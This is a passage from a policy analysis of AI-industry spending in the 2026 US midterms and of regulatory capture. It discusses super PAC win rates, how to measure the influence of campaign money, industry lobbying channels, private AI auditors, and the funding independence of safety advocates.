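Early counts seemed to favour Leading the Future. NDTV Profit reported that 41 of the group's 48 congressional candidates had won (85%), with two races undecided, compared with ten of Public First's 17 (59%). CBS News later projected that Leading the Future's candidate in one of the undecided races, Cindy Hyde-Smith, had lost the Mississippi Senate race (*Democrat Scott Colom wins Mississippi 2026 Senate race, flipping seat in upset*). The group's final win rate is therefore 85%, or 88% if its candidate won the other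 race.

Neither rate measures influence, because many of Leading the Future's candidates held safe seats. Suppose one group backs 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and eight who each have a 50% chance. It should expect about 43 wins from 48, or 90%, even if its money has no effect. Another group backs 17 candidates who each have a 50% chance, so it should expect 8.5 wins. If the first group wins 41 races and the second wins ten, the first has a much higher success rate. But the first has done slightly worse than expected and the second slightly better, and both differences are small enough to be luck.

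The real groups backed candidates with a wider range of chances of winning, but the same problem arises. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* reports that Leading the Future supported Julia Letlow in Louisiana and Kevin Hern in Oklahoma, who were already front-runners with President Trump's endorsement. Donors like to be on good terms with people who are about to hold power. A Republican lobbyist said in The Straits Times' *US midterms* that "money flows to where the power is perceived to be".

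In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) calls this the "back the winners" strategy, in which small donations to near-certain winners reward loyalty and improve a group's win record. White also counted 12 competitive races called by the day after the election, and the side backed by crypto and AI groups lost nine of them. Most of the money on the losing side was the $64 million that the crypto industry spent against Sherrod Brown, who won election back to the Senate, so these losses don't show that AI money fails either.

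A seat that is safe in November may have had a real contest in the primary, and Leading the Future concentrated on primaries. For example, it spent more than $1 million to help Melissa Bean win a Democratic primary in Illinois. Even in primaries, the success rate depends on whether one counts races or money. White's *Election results* lists 88 seats where crypto or AI groups spent money in primaries. They got the result they wanted in 80 of them (91%), but only 72% of the money was on the winning side, because they spent more on some of the races they lost.

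The national swing also distorts the comparison. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were angry about living costs and the war in Iran. Several of Public First's losing candidates were Republicans. In one Florida district, it spent about $857,000 supporting a Republican, while Leading the Future spent about $260,000 supporting the Democratic incumbent. The incumbent won by five points, but that doesn't mean Leading the Future spent its money more skilfully.

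Cost per winner is no better as a measure. Public First alone reported spending $63 million, but Sledge counted only $50.7 million from both networks together in the congressional primaries, and Miller and colleagues report that both largely withdrew from the general election. Public First's total must therefore include other spending. For example, UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Public First gave $3 million to a committee that supported Wiener.

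### Measuring what the money changed

To measure influence, researchers would need to compare candidates who received money with candidates who didn't but were similar in party, type of seat, fundraising and standing in the polls before the spending began. Even then, a donor may know something the polls don't show, such as that a candidate campaigns well.

The economist Steven Levitt reduced this problem in a 1994 study of US House elections by looking at candidates who faced each other more than once. Each candidate's talent should have stayed about the same, so he could compare changes in spending with changes in the vote. He found that extra spending had very little effect.

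Experiments give stronger evidence. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments. Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom people voted for in general elections. They did find effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party. But most of the experiments tested canvassing, calls and letters, while super PACs spend heavily on television. Alan Gerber and colleagues (2011) randomised when and where about $2 million of television advertising for the governor of Texas ran. The ads strongly affected voters' preferences, but the effect soon faded.

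This research suggests that Leading the Future was right to prefer primaries. It also suggests that Public First's late advertising for Bores wasn't necessarily a mistake, because early advertising might have worn off before anyone voted. The studies don't estimate the effect of AI super PACs, whose advertisements may also provoke attacks or attract news coverage.

A group could learn more from its own campaigns by randomly choosing which areas see its advertisements first, then polling voters in those areas and elsewhere. It couldn't learn much from whether its candidates win. Suppose its money raises a candidate's chance of winning a close race from 50% to 60%, which would be a large effect. Researchers would need about 770 close races, with spending in half of them, to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect at the usual level of statistical significance. The House has only 435 seats,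 and most of them aren't close.

Researchers should also check what the winners do in office. Leading the Future backed Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's Republican sponsor. His votes may please the group, but he had already taken up AI policy, so they wouldn't show that its money influenced him. A better test would compare legislators who had similar views before the election, only some of whom received money.

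### When the money became the issue

In South Carolina, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham, a Republican who wanted more data centres. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and set up a website under that name. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) describes an advertisement that accused data centres of paying for Graham's campaign to avoid regulation. Andrews won by 4.4 points. A candidate can't simply refuse such support, because super PACs must spend independently of the candidates they help.

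The attack may have hurt Graham, but a comparison with Mississippi suggests that a Republican with no connection to data centres could probably have lost South Carolina too. Trump won South Carolina by 18 points in 2024, and the swing to the Democrats was about 22 points. He won Mississippi by 20, and the swing there was just over 20, with Hyde-Smith losing narrowly to an opponent who campaigned mainly on living costs and healthcare. This is only a rough check, because the two states differ in other ways and Leading the Future backed both losing senators.

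The spending also caused trouble for the donors. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had promised Leading the Future $50 million. They gave half of it. After the Bores primary, many OpenAI employees objected, and Brockman told staff he had no plans to give the rest, calling the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson that he wouldn't give again. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics clearly wasn't working, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

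Some winners then rejected what their backers wanted. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's election for governor, but he supported state AI rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, called for federal safeguards and said AI could "destroy our kids".

The money could still help block a federal AI law, which is much easier than passing one. A few grateful senators may be enough for a donor who wants no law, but a donor who wants a strong law needs far more allies, so equal spending doesn't give the two sides equal influence.

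### Did public opinion matter more?

In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters expected AI to do more harm than good. This shows how unpopular the industry had become, but not how many people chose a candidate because of AI. Someone who distrusts AI may have chosen a senator because of food prices. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare voters who belonged to the same party, had similar views on the economy, and disagreed only about AI.

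Ballot measures are better evidence because voters aren't choosing a candidate or party. Voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local measures that day. Politicians had noticed this opposition before the election. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio welcomed data centres as the state's lieutenant governor, but later sponsored a bill to stop households from paying for the power lines that data centres need. He still lost the election to Sherrod Brown.

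Public opinion may also have limited where the industry spent. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested general elections, and campaign finance observers told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. Leading the Future says it preferred primaries because money does more there to make candidates known, and both explanations could be true.

The results suggest that public opinion constrained politicians more than AI money did, and that the general swing against Republicans affected who won more than either did. But most of that public opinion was about data centres, jobs and electricity bills. On a question few voters follow, such as who audits an AI developer, legislators have less to fear from the public and donors may have more influence.

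### The choice for a donor

A donor who wants stricter AI rules should first estimate the price of changing a result. Suppose that $2 million raises a candidate's chance of winning a close primary by five percentage points. On average, changing one result would cost

$2 million ÷ 0.05 = $40 million

That is a lot to pay for one vote among 435 in the House, but it could be reasonable for someone who would write the law and persuade colleagues to support it. The best opportunities are therefore close primaries with a candidate who has already worked on AI. Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, may be an example. She narrowly won her primary after a Public First committee spent more than $1.6 million to help her, though nobody knows whether she would have lost without that spending.

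Some donors care less about winning particular seats than about protecting candidates from intimidation. They could promise to defend any legislator the industry attacks for supporting a safety law, and spend nothing if no attack comes. That might reassure legislators more cheaply than backing many candidates. But opponents could use the help against the legislator, as Leading the Future did when its advertisements criticised Bores for accepting help from rival AI groups.

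Staying out avoids such attacks and the expense of advertisements that an opponent's advertisements cancel out. But if every safety donor stayed out, politicians might again fear the industry's money more than they need to. One donor's absence matters much less when others are already defending the same candidates, and that donor can save the money for a race the others have overlooked.

It is too late to influence who will write the laws of 2027, but a donor could pay for policy experts whom Wiener, Rutinel and other new members can consult, or for research into which audits work. Companies will keep lobbying between elections. Leading the Future plans to spend again in 2028, and the Guardrails Alliance plans to oppose its candidates. Anyone who wants to take part has time to write down each candidate's chances before the spending starts and to set up a proper test of the advertisements.

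## Keeping companies and donors from capturing the agenda

AI companies can influence what elected officials do even if they can't decide who wins elections. Officials need technical advice and researchers need computers, and AI companies can supply both. If companies use this influence to turn policy away from the public interest, that is regulatory capture. Companies and donors can capture auditors and charities that depend on their money in much the same way.

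### Why AI is prone to capture

In his classic 1971 account of regulatory capture, the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and shape it for their own benefit. One of his examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which hadn't allowed any new major airlines since its creation in 1938. Small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little. Suppose a rule costs each of 300 million people $1 a year and brings three companies $100 million each. Hardly anyone would spend an afternoon fighting it, but each company could afford a team of lobbyists to defend it.

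Later researchers pointed out that companies also gain from weak rules, or from strict ones that nobody enforces. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues defined capture broadly enough to include these cases. On their definition, capture occurs when industry influence causes a policy that goes against the public interest, which excludes bad laws that companies had no part in and good laws that they lobbied for. The definition is hard to apply because people disagree about what the public interest is. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation.

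*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists three conditions that make capture more likely: fast innovation, regulators who know less than the companies, and concentrated resources. All three apply to AI. Regulators have to revise their tests and thresholds often, and each revision gives lobbyists another chance to influence them after the public has stopped paying attention. The yearly review of numerical thresholds suggested earlier has this drawback. Many of the people who understand the newest models work for the companies that built them, so officials who know they lack expertise ask those companies for help. The same few companies own much of the computing power that outsiders would need to check their answers.

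### How companies influence policy

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, including one group interview. Thirteen were with people in the United States, including congressional staff, academics, think-tank experts and grant-makers, and four were with people at European or British organisations. Nobody they approached worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The table shows the channels of influence that interviewees mentioned most often.

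| Channel | How it works | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer officials towards certain problems and solutions | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbyists and executives meet officials, including at dinners and other social events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Research money and computing power influence what academics study | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold facts or publicise only favourable ones | 9 |
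| Status | Officials defer to admired executives and engineers | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies pay for content, host events with news outlets and befriend journalists | 7 |

Donations came up in only four interviews. That was before Leading the Future existed, so experts might well give a different answer now.

A company's influence over the agenda can be hard to notice because the company may never ask for anything. A former congressional staffer said companies like to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics. The staffer's side felt it was "just losing". Civil society groups with no engineers tend to drop out of such arguments, even when the underlying question is political.

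Most of the interviewees did not think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They mainly feared weak regulation or none. The sample was small and not random, and it left out the companies' own account of their actions. The counts measure how many experts considered a channel important, not how often it worked.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are less cautious in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They identified 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 cases in 100 articles published around the EU AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. The most common patterns involved claims such as "regulation stifles innovation" and the evasion or disputed interpretation of existing laws. The catalogue of tactics is useful, but a count of such statements can't show how much policy companies have captured, because some people who say regulation stifles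 innovation believe it, and some are right about a particular rule.

### What companies put in writing

US agencies generally have to invite and consider written comments before issuing a rule. Researchers have worried that companies could use this process to swamp regulators with technical material that nobody else can check. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They excluded comments shorter than two pages and near-identical ones from mass campaigns, then used AI models to extract the sources each comment cited.

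Businesses cited less than most other commenters. In comments of the same length, universities gave 2.4 times as many citations as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations, which usually represent businesses, cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, so companies may be leaving the formal arguments to them.

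The study also found that about half of business comments cited the organisation's own work, a share not reliably different from that of other groups. Of 779 commenters, 38 produced 55% of all self-citations, an average of 55 each, compared with about four for each of the others that cited themselves. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society groups and ten were businesses. An official who wants independent evidence therefore has to check who wrote the cited sources, regardless of who sent the comment.

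Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone, which seems right. Their description of civil society groups as "honest brokers" who widen regulators' choices is less convincing. A group can cite forty sources, all chosen to support the same conclusion, and the researchers didn't examine how commenters used their sources or whether regulators were persuaded. Companies may also write less because they have already made their case in person. Lobbying records fit that explanation, since industry hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023.

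### Do safety rules protect large companies?

Opponents of AI regulation often say large companies want it because it would keep out competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then advising President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had supported exemptions for smaller firms.

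The worry is reasonable in principle, because compliance often costs about the same whatever a company's size. If testing and paperwork cost $5 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% of it on compliance, while one with $50 million would spend 10%. But SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so even the smallest of these would spend about 1%.

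The companies' behaviour also counts against the accusation. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the stricter SB 1047, which they should have welcomed if they had expected it to protect them from competition. Only three interviews in the study by Wei and colleagues touched on companies using AI policy to affect competition. One expert said regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator but accepts that technology companies have rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades.

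Companies may have more reason to seek protection now. Another of the three experts thought AI developers weren't seeking it because their products weren't yet a commercial success, but the leading developers' products now are. A former congressional staffer described a subtler motive, which is that a large company may ask the government to require what it already does, so that it pays nothing extra while its competitors have to catch up. This could apply to Anthropic, which already published safety plans when it endorsed SB 53.

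But a company can gain from a rule that is also good for the public. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, for example, adequate standards helped because they let the developer and the specialist make a commitment that neither could make alone. Accusations of capture can also serve a commercial interest. Wei and colleagues question whether some accusations from companies and investors, including Andreessen Horowitz, are sincere.

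The accusation is therefore weak against the transparency laws passed so far. It would be stronger against a licensing system with high fixed costs, or against a ban on publishing model weights, which could remove the main competition to the leading companies' paid services.

### Do companies use safety to avoid binding rules?

The opposite accusation is that companies talk about safety so that governments will leave them alone. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) distinguishes two ways of using technology for this purpose. A company can design a product to fall outside an existing law, or use a technical practice to influence what future laws require.

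Their example of avoidance is Google's 2021 response to the draft EU AI Act. Google wanted the act to give priority to techniques that protect privacy by keeping developers from handling people's data directly. It also noted that developers using these techniques would struggle to prove that their data met the act's requirements, or to give regulators access to it. The techniques may protect privacy, but they would also have made developers harder to inspect.

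Testing of AI models is the main example of how companies influence future laws. Companies say their tests are rigorous enough to show when a model needs stronger safeguards, but also that the science of testing is "nascent" and therefore too young for detailed legislation. In his 2024 letter on SB 1047, Amodei called this "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge argue that the two claims support each other. In their account, governments fund more research on testing, the research makes voluntary testing look more respectable, and binding rules keep being postponed. The AI Now Institute, which is critical of the industry, makes a similar point about 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the US government's AI safety institute while much of the industry was fighting SB 1047.

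Officials can also mistake a company's description of a method for a guarantee. A document from the European Parliament's archives said that Constitutional AI, Anthropic's form of the AI feedback described earlier, "ensures" that a model follows its written principles, although no training method can ensure this. This resembles safety-washing, except that the audience is a public body that might otherwise have arranged its own checks.

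Yew and Judge don't claim that these practices are useless, or that companies always adopt them to avoid regulation. Their evidence is mostly public statements, which can't show motives. A company can also honestly believe that it is too early to legislate, since detailed rules for an immature technology do go out of date. One test of this is to ask what evidence would make legislation appropriate, and see whether the company supports a law once that evidence exists. Anthropic passes this test reasonably well, since it cautiously favoured the amended SB 1047 and later endorsed SB 53. But its support for the milder law doesn't show that it would accept a ban on dangerous releases.

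### Telling capture from honest agreement

A law that a company likes isn't necessarily a captured one, because companies and the public sometimes want the same thing. These questions help to separate the two:

1. Would well-informed people with no financial interest support the measure even if the company opposed it?
2. Does it require the company to do something costly that it wasn't already doing?
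3. Does somebody outside the industry set the standard and decide who has met it?
4. Does it burden smaller competitors more than the danger they pose can justify?
5. Does the company ask for the same thing in private as in public?

Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Outsiders can rarely see this private lobbying, but legislatures could publish the amendments that companies send them. That would make it easy to spot a company that publicly praises a bill while asking a committee to delete its penalties.

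The table applies some of these questions to recent proposals that AI companies have supported.

| Proposal | Does it bind AI companies? | Who sets the standard? | What companies could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | No | The companies that signed | A reason to oppose laws |
| Embedded evaluators | Only by their own promise | Whoever writes the evaluators' terms | More trust in their safety claims |
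| Coordination on pace | Only if a government enforces it | The companies, unless a government takes part | Relief from the race, or a protected lead |
| SB 813 (California) | Only those that seek certification | Approved private bodies | Protection in lawsuits |
| AB 1405 (California) | No, it regulates auditors | The state | More credible audits |

President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on September 29, 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have internal controls on its most advanced models, a team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Safety advocates have asked for much of this, so the accord does well on the first question, but it does badly on the third. Business Standard's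 *US AI accord* explains that the government won't appoint an auditor or specify how to test the models, and that the companies will meet regularly to set the standards themselves. A company that breaks its promise faces no penalty, and the accord doesn't slow the race in Gan's model.

The accord isn't yet capture, because the government has given up nothing in return for it. It would become capture if the companies used it to defeat a binding law that would have served the public better. The text leaves room for laws that turn its measures into requirements, so advocates could ask each signatory whether they would support one. The answer from OpenAI's signatory, Greg Brockman, would be especially informative because he had been a large donor to Leading the Future. Praising voluntary measures commits a company to very little. In June, for instance, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic,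 OpenAI and Google had all welcomed an order from Trump that set up voluntary reviews of advanced models.

Amodei went further that September, in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them and that the industry coordinate how fast it develops AI. To its credit, Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators without waiting for its competitors. Evaluators inside a company could see a problem during training, months before an ordinary audit. But working alongside the people they judge could also make them less independent. US bank supervisors have long stationed staff in the largest banks, and a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had been too deferential. AI evaluators would be more independent if someone other than the company paid them, moved them to another company every year or two and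 guaranteed their right to publish.

Agreements between companies to limit the pace of AI development are easier to justify in the public interest, but they also carry a larger risk of abuse. Gan's model suggests that a common limit reduces danger far more than one company's restraint. However, competition law normally forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less, for good reason. A limit that let each company improve its models by the same amount each year would keep the leader in front for as long as it lasted. A government would need to supervise any such agreement and publish its terms, and the limit should depend on how dangerous a system is, regardless of who owns it.

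### The case for private oversight

California's SB 813 and AB 1405, which OpenAI and Anthropic backed, both rely on private inspectors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 allowed the state to approve private bodies to certify AI models, and gave developers of certified models some protection against injury lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed requiring AI auditors to register with the state and letting people report misconduct by auditors.

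*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) makes a respectable case for private oversight. It argues that governments move more slowly than AI and have too little money to invent new ways of regulating it. Under its proposal, a government decides what results it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them, and each AI company has to hire one. The regulators compete, which gives them a reason to find better and cheaper tests, and they could pay engineers more than a government can. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic, so the idea should be examined carefully, though his ties to those companies don't make it wrong.

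*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* adds that groups other than AI companies might also capture a central regulator. Doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies could lose income to AI, and might press the regulator to block useful products in the name of safety. If there were several private regulators instead, these groups would have no single target.

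The main objection is that companies may choose the most lenient inspector. Yew and Judge compare AI evaluators to credit-rating agencies, which before the 2008 financial crisis earned their fees from the banks whose bonds they rated. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and would lose the contract if it reported a serious fault. If it keeps quiet, there is a 5% chance that somebody finds out and the state fines it $10 million. The auditor would then keep $2 million in fees and lose an average of $500,000 in fines. To make reporting the fault more profitable than hiding it, the state would have to raise the chance of discovery above 20% or the fine above $40 million.

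The state could also stop companies from choosing their auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, in a study published in 2013. They assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were far less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories began to pollute less. AI audits would be harder to recheck, because judging a model is much harder than measuring smoke, but a state could assign AI auditors in the same way.

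*Both eyes open* (2023), which studies markets for private AI regulators, warns that badly chosen incentives would harm these markets, and that the markets can't replace a government's own ability to monitor AI. A government that can't judge an AI model will also struggle to judge the people who certify it, so private certification needs public experts who can repeat some of the tests. The legal protection that SB 813 offered also deserves caution. If a certificate shields a developer from lawsuits, a lenient certifier does more damage, because injured people lose one of the few other checks on the company. Supporters can reply that companies won't volunteer for certification without some reward, but a state could make it compulsory. AB 1405 is easier to support, since it restrains the inspectors and gives AI companies no special protection.

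### Can advocates be independent?

Advocates, like auditors, can depend on money from AI companies. Half of Public First Action's $80 million came from Anthropic, and critics see the company as funding a campaign for rules it is well placed to meet. When Anthropic announced its first donation in February 2026, it said that good regulation would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself.

Both sides have a point. Public First supports audits and transparency duties that would apply to Anthropic, and it began as a response to a well-funded opponent. But Anthropic's ban on using its money for elections has limited value, because its donation frees other donors' money for elections. Public First would better show its independence by publicly supporting a rule that Anthropic opposes. If it never does, outsiders will reasonably conclude that it depends too heavily on Anthropic's money to disagree.

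A few foundations pay for much of the work on AI safety. A research group that depends on Coefficient Giving, for example, has a reason to avoid criticising the foundation's priorities, even if nobody at the foundation would object. The foundation also has personal and financial ties to Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz, its main donor, was an early investor in the company, and Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the foundation, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Moskovitz has reportedly moved his investment into a non-profit vehicle so that he won't profit from it. Defenders of the foundation say that it paid for safety work when hardly anyone else would, and that without it more researchers would depend on AI companies.

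People also move between all these organisations. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded a research non-profit and then became head of safety at the US government's AI safety institute. Wei and colleagues give the more worrying example of Cédric O, a former French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for an exemption in the EU AI Act that would have helped it. Their interviewees disagreed about how serious this problem was in the United States, but several expected it to grow once the government had rules to enforce, because companies would compete to hire the people who wrote them.

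Donors can also place people in government. In 2023 Politico reported that Horizon, a non-profit funded largely by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), was paying the salaries of AI advisers in Congress and federal agencies. Horizon replied that it doesn't promote any particular policy. Politico also found that a programme backed by Google, Microsoft and other technology companies was paying the salaries of some congressional staff. Both arrangements give Congress expertise it doesn't pay for, and Congress should know who is paying for it.

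Attacking advocates' funding can be a way to silence them. In 2025, while defending itself against Elon Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticised it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a subpoena demanding his private messages about SB 53, a bill Encode was helping to pass. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk in the case and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding Encode. Encode said Musk was not funding it.

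OpenAI was entitled to ask whether its opponent in court was paying its critics, but it didn't need messages about a California bill to find out. A small charity may have to spend weeks and a good part of its budget on lawyers to answer such a subpoena. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, said publicly that the subpoenas didn't look good. Critics who publish a full list of their donors give companies much less excuse for such requests.

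### Safeguards and what they cost

Disclosure should come first because it is easy and the other safeguards depend on it. An advocacy group can publish the name of every large donor, the share of its budget each one provides and any conditions attached. Public bodies can publish records of their meetings with companies and the drafts they receive. Most of the experts in the 2024 interviews doubted that transparency would be enough. Disclosure also gives opponents material for attacks and will deter some donors. It has failed if the largest donor listed is an organisation that doesn't name its own donors. Even the study of capture by Wei and colleagues credits its funding to "gifts from RAND supporters" without naming them.

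An auditor should take no money directly from a company it audits, and an advocacy group could cap each company's share of its income. A cap can greatly reduce a group's income. If Public First Action had capped Anthropic's share of its income at 10% and raised the same $40 million from everyone else, it could have accepted only about $4.4 million from Anthropic, and its total would have fallen from $80 million to about $44 million. A cap fails if the company's money arrives by another route, such as coordinated gifts from its executives.

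Groups can look for more varied donors. If one foundation provides 60% of a charity's $3 million budget, the charity would need $1.8 million in savings to survive a year without it. If five donors gave equal amounts, the charity would need $600,000 to cover the loss of one. Finding and reporting to five donors takes staff time, though, and each may want something different. If all five follow the same adviser's recommendations, they act much like a single donor. Staff can check whether the variety is real by asking when the group last published something its biggest donor disliked.

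Cooling-off periods stop officials from going straight to a company they regulated, and stop company staff who join government from immediately overseeing their old employer. A year is long enough for some of their inside knowledge to go out of date. But a strict rule will put off some of the best candidates, and governments already struggle to hire people who understand advanced AI. A government could reduce this problem by paying people during the waiting period, or by letting new recruits work on any company except their last employer. If former officials can work as consultants on the same subject a month after leaving, the rule needs a wider definition of employment.

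Public technical expertise reduces dependence on companies the most, but it takes the longest to build. A government needs well-paid engineers, its own computing power and legal access to the models. This is expensive, and the experts may still absorb the industry's assumptions, since they trained at the same universities and read the same papers. A public institute should therefore publish as many of its results as security allows. Yew and Judge cite reporting that the British institute often keeps its findings, and the companies' responses to them, confidential. An institute has lost its independence if it needs a company's permission to report a fault or can't repeat a company's test without that company's help.
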